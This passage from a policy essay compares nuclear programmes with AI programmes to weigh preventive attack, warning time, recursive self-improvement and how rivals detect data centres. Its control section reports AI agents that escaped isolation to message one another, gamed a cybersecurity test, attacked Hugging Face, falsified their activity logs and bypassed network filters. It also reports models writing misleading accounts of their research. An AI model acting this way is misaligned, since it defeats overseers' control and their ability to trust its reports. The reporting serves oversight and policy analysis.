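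States in this model can only deploy first or come second. If they could also attack, a larger disaster would make attacking more attractive. A state that expects its rival to deploy faces an expected loss of 50 when D is 100 and 500 when D is 1,000. An attack that was certain to stop the rival would be worthwhile if the state lost less than that by attacking. But the attack would prevent the expected loss only if nobody else, including the attacker, later deployed an equally unsafe AGI.

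### Control of AI systems in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI show how well a leading developer can control its present systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that required them to break into software and retrieve a "flag" as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Many of them had impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained each flag.

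About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own activity records, although METR found only small falsifications. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's inquiry focused on one week and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

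In the second incident, on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training task found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The pause ended on 1 October. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that the company considered the incident less severe than earlier ones.

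These incidents are strong evidence that a developer can lose track of what its systems are doing, so even an honest assurance from a builder may be wrong. They are much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The agents in July were trying to get a better test score, they ran on OpenAI's own computers, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. To cause a global disaster, an AI would have to keep operating despite its developers' efforts to stop it and be able to do enormous damage. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the July attack a major warning shot and suggested it might be the last. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that such warnings will not slow the race, because they make the disaster look worse without changing who wins. OpenAI did stop work in September, but a pause of less than two weeks is a weak test of that prediction.

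### The case that the risk is small

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control of advanced AI by familiar means, such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes. They think a system prone to misreading its instructions in dangerous ways would fail at ordinary jobs long before anyone trusted it with something critical. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike also apply here. If a government with powerful AI would struggle to find every submarine or predict how every general would act, an AI acting alone would face the same physical limits while people tried to switch it off.

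The September incident gives this view some support, since OpenAI caught within minutes the kind of behaviour it had missed in July. The July attack is harder to reconcile with it, because hundreds of agents cooperated for days before the company understood what they were doing. A developer therefore cannot count on noticing failures while they are still small. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company itself concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

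Governments have no agreed way to settle disagreements about this risk. American and Soviet physicists could have checked Konopinski's calculation and reached the same answer, but two governments can study the same AI incident and disagree in good faith about what it implies. A builder that thinks the danger is small would probably see a strike made in the name of safety as an attempt to destroy its lead, and respond to it as such.

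## How much time would pass between warning and harm

Two governments that disagree about the danger of an AI project can still watch it, negotiate or wait for better evidence if they have time. The second premise of the argument for attack is that they do, because the harm comes some time after the first warning. This delay has three parts. Warning time runs from the first clear sign of a project to a working capability, such as a bomb that explodes in a test. Build-up time runs from that capability to power the state can use. The grace period runs from usable power to harm.

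A preventive attack is least risky during warning time, when the target cannot yet retaliate with what it is building. An attack becomes more dangerous during the build-up, but governments have still considered it, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969. Once the grace period begins, the threatened state must rely mainly on deterrence, defence and bargaining.

### The early nuclear arsenals

Hiroshima showed in August 1945 that atomic bombs worked, which gave the United States reason to expect a Soviet one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, and its build-up took about six more years. By widely used estimates, it had about five warheads in 1950 and about 200 in 1955, around the time it acquired bombers that could reach the United States and return. China's build-up was much slower. By the end of 1960, American intelligence was forecasting a Chinese test, which came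 in October 1964. China could threaten American bases and allies in Asia long before it had a missile that could reach the continental United States, in about 1981.

| | American bomb, seen from Japan | Soviet bomb, seen from the United States | Chinese bomb, seen from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | None | August 1945 | Late 1960 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | October 1964 |
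| Warheads about a year later | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Warheads about six years later | 440 | 200 | 75 |
| Able to strike the other's homeland | August 1945 | Mid-1950s | About 1981 |
| First use in war | August 1945 | Never | Never |

Only 21 days separated the first American test from the destruction of Hiroshima. The United States needed no build-up because it already had bombers within range, control of the air and a war to fight. It destroyed two cities when it had hardly any other bombs. The length of the build-up therefore depended less on the bomb than on whether the state already had a way to deliver it. By contrast, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949 and China did in 1964, the United States still had years to act before either rival could do comparable damage to American cities.

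### Intelligence recursion

Estimates of the warning time before superintelligence depend mostly on the intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. If its developer made 10,000 copies, the copies would on paper equal a million human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Progress could plausibly speed up far less than the research workforce grows, because researchers also need chips for their experiments, and copying an AI does not create more chips.

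A tenfold speed-up would quickly widen a small lead. Suppose a state six months ahead starts a recursion while its rival continues at the ordinary pace. Six months later, the leader has made five years' progress and the rival half a year's, so the lead has grown from six months to five years.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. They were replying to David Abecassis, whom they understand to expect days to weeks. Abecassis gives no such figure in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he warns that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. He also argues that the step from an acceptable use of AI, such as automated programming, to a decisive weapon could be very short. A state that waits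 for the recursion to start would be reacting as late as possible.

Nobody has run a recursion, so neither estimate rests on observation. "Months to years" also includes both recursions that would leave a rival enough time to respond and recursions that would not. The rival would have to notice the recursion, decide what to do and then act. Israel took about half a year to raid the reactor at al Kibar after getting firm evidence of it, and that was a single building. If a rival needed three months to detect a recursion and three more to disrupt it, a five-month recursion would finish before the rival could stop it. Preparing the sabotage in advance would shorten only the last step. Hendrycks and Khoja's optimism about timing is also hard to square with their statement elsewhere in the essay that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" its research reaches machine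 speed.

In formal models, the pace of AI progress depends heavily on how much each improvement in AI speeds up further research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI research to a process that can go critical. Above the critical point, an improvement in AI improves research enough to produce further improvements that amplify it. Below that point, the effect of each improvement dies away but can still add up. If each gain produced another 80% as large, for example, the total would be five times the original gain. In the paper's fastest scenario, which illustrates one choice of parameters and is not a forecast, the time from AGI to superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than half a year. A milder scenario matters more for warning time. In it, AI research passes the critical point without an obvious takeoff, so a rival watching for a sudden jump might see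 nothing unusual.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that self-improvement might only multiply the speed of progress, or that its gains might quickly shrink to nothing. If it did take off, each new model could be so much more capable than the last that society would have no chance to learn from survivable harm done by systems in between, which is one of governments' best sources of warning.

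### How much AI research AI now does

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up AI research but not yet doing it alone. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of the company's AI research and development, with humans still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration.

On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the article describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, while Hendrycks and colleagues use "recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research. AI might also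 contribute a lot to particular models without speeding up the whole process much. Still, a foreign government could draw opposite conclusions from the two statements about how close Google was to a recursion.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced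 a better score, and both wrote up their results misleadingly. Newer models that probably knew the human method still did not match it, which suggests that they struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out.

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

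That conclusion calls for some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubling would also fit a decade of progress into five years, which is far short of the tenfold speed-up in the recursion example.

The doubling also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has progressed on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. That comparison covers one company over about a year, so we can't tell from it whether the faster pace will last.

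Smaller tests show how quickly AI is improving as a research assistant. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, so the figure may not apply to other research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If that continues, the tests meant to give warning will become less reliable as recursive self-improvement gets closer.

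### From a capable model to usable power

A state with superintelligence would still have to turn designs into weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how much the need for physical work would slow technological progress. A simple model suggests that a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce more than a century of progress in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper assumes that the same result would take a ten-thousandfold increase. It still concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

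That would make technology advance about ten times faster than usual. At that pace, the Soviet build-up would have taken about seven months instead of six years, and China's about 20 months instead of 17 years. These figures are crude, because designing a factory ten times faster does not necessarily mean building it ten times faster. But they suggest that the build-up could become dangerously short, though not instantaneous.

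The time between warning and harm depends heavily on the weapon. A cyberweapon travels over existing networks, much as the American bomb of 1945 could be delivered by aircraft that were already available. The satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that might overcome a nuclear arsenal would take far longer to build, and a rival could observe some of that build-up. A nuclear-armed state would therefore probably have more time before it lost its deterrent than before it suffered a serious cyberattack. An AI that escaped its developers' control might need no build-up by any government, and it could do harm before the state that built it had gained any usable power.

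Today's models also take time to become useful in ordinary work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models at the top of the capabilities index fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. A government that judged a rival's power by its benchmark scores could therefore act too early. The tests are much weaker evidence of how long a superintelligence would need, since it would not have the same weaknesses.

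### Many steps, or one

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, argues that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, rather than in a sudden leap. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, involve so much chance and interaction that even a hugely intelligent AI could not simply calculate the right answer. Scientists would have to validate discoveries and manufacturers would have to make the products, so many advantages would take years to become tangible. No single moment would then give one state absolute dominance or justify a war. Mazarr therefore recommends making societies harder to hurt rather than threatening attacks.

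Powell's model supports part of this, because states can adjust to a large shift in power if it comes slowly enough. But Mazarr's conclusion holds only if the steps are slow as well as numerous, and small steps can come quickly. In the earlier example, where war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, the limit was a shift of about 11 percentage points per period. Two five-point steps in one period would be safe, but three would not. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a series of transformative changes may be a better picture than a single step, but it reaches this view by considering the possibility that progress keeps accelerating.

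Gradual progress also makes it harder for a state to decide when to stop a rival. The MIRI essay compares it to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response individually. AI's contribution to research will grow smoothly, so the state watching its rival might never be able to identify the day a recursion began. Each step would be tolerable, but their combined effect might not be, and by the time that became obvious, an attack could be useless.

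Mazarr and Abecassis agree that there may be no clear trigger. Mazarr thinks this makes war less likely, while Abecassis thinks it makes deterrence less likely to work. Both can be right, and the nuclear record includes both outcomes. North Korea moved from a disputed stock of plutonium to a tested bomb over 12 years without being attacked. Iran also advanced in stages, enriching its uranium further and enlarging its stock, but Israel and the United States eventually attacked at a time of their own choosing, even without an obvious threshold.

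Mazarr accepted that leaders who expected a sudden, lopsided advantage might still attack, but saw little sign of such thinking in Washington or Beijing. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts viewed the contest as gradual and cared as much about applying AI widely as about having the best model. These views may change if the acceleration METR found continues.

### Would a faster race be safer?

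Reaching AGI sooner might reduce the risk of war if the wait for it is dangerous. The volume by Kreps and colleagues contains opposing views on this. Sarah Kreps, who with Fuhrmann compiled the data on attacks against nuclear programmes, thinks the greatest danger lies in an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open race would shorten the uncertainty. Once developed, AGI might also reduce the risk of war by helping leaders predict how an adversary was likely to interpret a blockade or sanctions.

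Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers the speed itself dangerous. In 2025 he observed that leading companies gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also notes that the Cold War balance stabilized only after years of strategic thinking and diplomacy. AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months, so a state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information.

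Kreps wants to shorten the dangerous period, but Brundage expects racing to make each year of it more dangerous. In an example with invented numbers, a 1% annual risk of war adds up to about 18% over 20 years. If racing cut the period to five years, the total would fall to about 10% at an annual risk of 2%, stay at about 18% at 4%, and rise to about 34% at 8%. Racing would help only if it shortened the period by a larger factor than it raised the yearly risk.

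Kreps assumes that states can observe one another's benchmark results, scale of training and other signs of progress, but concedes that a state that discloses its progress while its rival stays secret may lose out. Competition gives companies and governments more reason to hide their work, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate. The Soviet test of 1949 is also a poor historical example, because it did not end the ambiguity. The Korean War began the following year, and the Cuban missile crisis happened when both sides had thousands of warheads. Relations became steadier as each side grew confident that its forces could survive an attack, which took much longer than building a bomb.

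Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how long the dangerous period would last. In 2025 Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Epoch's tests show that models could not yet do this as of November 2026. But if METR is right about the pace of AI progress, Kreps's period of ambiguity may be much shorter than she expected, even if nobody deliberately speeds up that progress.

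### The benefits arrive before the harm

A bomb programme offers a country little until it produces a bomb, apart from some useful reactor technology. An AI programme brings benefits much earlier. Companies sell each model while they train the next, and businesses, hospitals and armies reorganise their work around these models. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this dependence as self-reinforcing, because people lose the skills they would need to take back a task and "pressing the off switch" becomes more and more disruptive. They present this as a way to lose control of AI gradually, but it also makes a preventive attack more disruptive.

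A government that waits will have better evidence of the danger, but C, the full cost of attacking in the earlier sum, will be higher. Early in a project, a successful attack would mostly deprive the target of future benefits. Later, it could interrupt the target's hospitals, banks and armed forces, giving its government more reason to retaliate. The attacker's own companies would also suffer if they used the target's AI. MIRI's essay favours limits on chip production or large data centres because rivals could monitor them early, but accepts that such limits would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

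How fast the harm a strike would do grows over time depends partly on whether an attacker can interrupt the training of a new model without disabling the models already in use. Destroying a reactor under construction doesn't cut off anyone's electricity, but the same data centre can train a new model and run services that people rely on.

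## What rivals can see of an AI programme

Anyone can buy a satellite image of a large data centre, but the image will not show what the computers inside are doing. The premise that progress is hidden may therefore refer to the existence of a project, the resources that go into it, the capability of the resulting AI, or the purpose it will serve. In the nuclear cases, governments often knew much more about one of these than another. Israel could see the reactor at Osirak but had to guess at Iraq's plans for it, and in 2003 the United States went to war over an Iraqi programme that no longer existed.

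### Nuclear signatures and their AI counterparts

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes special plants. A reactor is a large and distinctive building, and a second plant must extract its plutonium before it can be used in a bomb. Enrichment plants are easier to hide, but inspectors who get inside can measure how much uranium there is and how far the owner has enriched it. Most states that built a bomb also tested one, which confirmed to other states that they had it.

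| What an observer wants to know | Signs of a nuclear programme | Signs of an AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Does a project exist? | Reactors, enrichment and extraction plants | Data centres, with their cooling equipment and power supply |
| How large are its inputs? | Kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium | Number and type of chips, electricity use |
| How far has it got? | Level of enrichment, a test explosion | Released models and published results |
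| What is it for? | Enrichment far beyond what power stations need, work on warheads | No reliable physical sign |

The comparison is weakest on the material itself. Uranium enriched to 60% is measurably closer to a bomb and has few civilian uses, so an inspector can learn about both progress and purpose from one measurement. An AI chip is a piece of equipment, more like a centrifuge than uranium, and the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Training produces a file of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model can do from the size of the file.

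### What satellites and public records reveal

The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for 99 large AI data centres, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. According to its *Methodology*, analysts gather leads from news stories, company announcements and social media, then search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. American building and air-quality permits, many of them online, often give the number and size of the generators.

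Cooling is the most useful clue because the electricity chips use ends up as heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch counts the cooling units, measures their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove and converts that into electrical power. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

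The method can also go badly wrong. Epoch's analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. In December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

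Epoch's study of a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can learn about a Chinese site without its owner's help. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. In the other two zones they found four buildings that looked complete. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans indicated that three of the four were running.

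They estimated that these three buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips. They put Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate calls for caution partly because nobody outside Huawei saw the chips. Cottier and Bye inferred which chip models were installed from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale.

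Observers can learn a great deal about a strategic rival's facility from commercial photographs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, which gave observers about 20 months' notice. Rivals can see that a site of this size exists and roughly how large it is.

Researchers have disagreed about how much such methods can reveal. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch's power estimates hold up where it can check them, which answers part of that objection, but it still has to infer the type of chip. The Federation's study found that official timelines and company publications did not always match the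 activity visible at two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, so images can expose overstated progress as well as undisclosed work.

Public claims about China's AI computing capacity are plentiful and hard to reconcile. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity, against an official target of 105 for 2025. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a gigawatt site and switched on part of it. That site would be several times the size of Horinger. Yet in November, after a broad search, Cottier and Bye named only two other Chinese sites as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The two accounts could both be right if most of Z.ai's site was still idle, but a rival government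 would form a very different picture of China's capacity depending on which one it relied on.

### Could a state hide a large training run?

Horinger's builders made no apparent effort to hide it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection fails when sites are smaller or their owners conceal them. It puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs industrial cooling that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with a tenth as many chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with a hundredth as many fits in a shipping container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

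Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who actively tried could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A secret site with 100,000 would have more capacity than Epoch's central estimate for Horinger, but less than a tenth of Colossus 2's. So a state might conceal a serious research effort, but probably not a project as large as the biggest American ones.

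Koopmanschap and Barten also tried to estimate the maximum size of a hidden data centre by counting chips, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips produced, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. One hidden site could contain at most that many, though the estimate is not evidence that such a site exists. Data centres also need many other specialised parts, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that suppliers' records may therefore help reveal a hidden one.

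*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that underwater data centres are technically feasible but would make sense only to an operator that cared more about concealment than about cost or performance. Large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater and much easier underground. The obvious nuclear precedent for an underground site is Iran's enrichment halls at Fordow, although burying them did not keep them secret.

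A developer could spread a training run over many places instead of hiding one big site. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates constantly, so companies put them in one building. Newer methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model and merge the changes only occasionally, so the links between sites can be much slower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four US regions matched the quality of one trained in a single data centre.

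Scaling up from there to the largest models is harder. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a well-resourced developer could spread a large run over many small sites, but that efficiency drops sharply as the number of sites grows. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary ones. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for ordinary runs, but Epoch did not expect them to catch up this decade.

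That forecast is about start-ups and volunteers who pool spare computers. A government could give a secret project far more chips than they could gather, so the forecast is less reassuring about states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect leading training runs within a decade.

A developer could also divide a training run among a few very large sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would be visible from space, but an observer could not tell which ones were being used for the run.

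Small sites can still be detected by their electricity use. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100 chips, with their cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities have found hidden loads of about that size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing some 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The power company compared readings from about 9,000 devices across its network to find where electricity was being lost, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

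But this method needs readings from inside the grid. A government can use it to find a secret project run by one of its own companies, whereas a foreign government would need the host's cooperation or access to its utilities' computers. If the host government is running the project, it can withhold the readings. Parshall's work is therefore more relevant to agreed inspection than to spying.

Hiding a project also slows it down. Parshall estimates about 20,000 H100s would need two years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ calculations. Because chips and methods keep improving, a run that takes much longer than the optimal length will finish after one that started later on better equipment. A state in a race therefore has a reason to build quickly in the open, unless it thinks a rival would attack a project that is visible.

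### Why hardware is a poor guide to purpose

An observer that has found every large data centre in a rival country still has to work out what they are doing. Epoch notes that companies may use the same sites to experiment on, train and run models. Epoch often cannot tell which company uses a site, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from other firms on secret terms. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power without better information about who the users are.

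Electricity use can partly reveal whether a datacentre is training AI. Training tends to make power use rise and fall regularly, because thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a sensor clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The signal is harder to pick out at a whole facility's meter. The meter detects a repeating schedule, which other kinds of work can also produce.

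Even a perfect detector of training would not show what a model was being trained to do, which is the more important question. Training a customer-service model can look the same from outside as training a model that designs its own successors. When such self-improvement began, a company might move chips from serving customers to research without building anything or using more electricity, so daily satellite photographs of the site could miss the change that a rival most feared.

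Nuclear technology is also dual-use, and Iran has always described its enrichment as peaceful. But power stations do not need uranium enriched to 60%, so a state's purpose becomes clearer as it gets closer to a bomb. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to keep improving their models at every stage, so their purpose may become no clearer as they approach superintelligence.

### Capabilities that leave no trace outside

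Capability is the best-hidden part of an AI programme, because it depends on methods as well as hardware. Parshall takes training methods to be improving about threefold a year, so developers need a third as much compute each year for the same result. At that rate, a laboratory whose secret methods were two years ahead could match a rival with nine times as many chips. Epoch's finding that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 is useful for comparing hardware, but a government could not safely conclude from it that Huawei's customers were behind in capability by a fixed amount.

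DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025, when it released its R1 model. R1 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which DeepSeek attributed partly to better algorithms. Financial markets fell sharply. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to *The Cipher Brief*, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

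The episode is weaker evidence of secrecy than it appears, because DeepSeek was a known company that published its work and let anyone download its models. Observers who count chips can be surprised even by a developer that is hiding very little. The same passage suggests that US intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research. Houghton's explanation for the failure to foresee the Soviet bomb, that nobody had organised the intelligence work properly, may apply here too.

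Unreleased models are harder for rivals to observe. According to Brundage, leading companies sometimes held back new models for many months around 2023. A government project with no customers could keep a model secret for much longer, and photographs of its cooling towers would not show what the model could do.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three scenarios for a Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's Mythos. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and everyone else hears only rumours. In another, it is released to the public with little interference. In the third, ministries get access first, then trusted companies and eventually consumers.

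Developers do not fully know what their own systems can do either. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A model may also improve greatly when given better tools or more time on a problem. A spy who copied every internal report would therefore get only the developer's own uncertain estimate, with no physical measure of progress like the weight of Iraq's uranium.

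### False alarms and missed warnings

Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that these difficulties undermine MAIM, because a state must recognise a dangerous project in time to sabotage it. Arnold first objects that advocates of MAIM rely too much on chips, data centres and total compute. New algorithms, model architectures and more efficient use of data could matter just as much and are much harder to observe.

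Speed makes this worse. A building like those at Horinger takes years to construct, but a developer can install a better algorithm on machines it already owns. Arnold fears that a breakthrough could be over before a rival understood it clearly. Development is also spread across many organisations. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on leading models, some with several sites, as well as European ones such as Mistral. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help if development later becomes less centralised, but Arnold replies that such tools may not exist until AI has passed the critical thresholds.

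Arnold's remaining objection is that a rival cannot easily tell surveillance from theft. To watch a rival, a state needs agents or hackers inside the rival's laboratories, and they can also steal what they find. The rival may respond with tighter secrecy, or with false information that makes its progress look slower than it is. During the Cold War the superpowers tacitly tolerated some spying, but botched missions still almost led to dangerous escalation.

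One possible mistake is a false alarm. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is really preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. American sabotage then provokes retaliation. Another possible mistake is missing real progress, as when American agencies overlook a powerful new architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. Arnold adds that each side may fear that its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence and will attack, which gives it a reason to attack first.

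Visible hardware is a poor basis for action, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has begun a secret bid for superintelligence, and then sees a huge new data centre. If a rival making such a bid would build one 90% of the time, and a rival that was only expanding its cloud business would do so 60% of the time, the government should raise its estimate to only about 14%.

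Now suppose it is looking for a bomb programme, starts from the same 10%, and finds uranium enriched to 60%. If 90% of bomb programmes would produce such uranium but only 5% of civilian ones, the estimate rises to 67%. The data centre may be easier to see than the uranium, but it is much weaker evidence.

A worried observer may also treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a vast military complex under construction near Beijing may partly or even mainly conceal a data-centre campus for AGI. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large AI facilities there, but adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to hide them. It would, but such evidence would also be missing if the site were an ordinary command centre. Many American analysts reasoned the same way about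 Iraq in 2002.

Arnold's criticism is strongest against a policy of sabotage that depends on catching the decisive moment. It is weaker against a policy that targets something large and slow to build, such as a very big data centre, because rivals can see that part of an AI programme. Such a policy would avoid many missed warnings but cause more false alarms, since most big data centres serve ordinary customers. In the example by Jelnov and colleagues, a hidden weapon was more likely with moderately accurate intelligence than with none. Observation of AI may well fall in that middle range, where a government has reason for alarm but too little information to rule out a threat.

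### A threshold without a test

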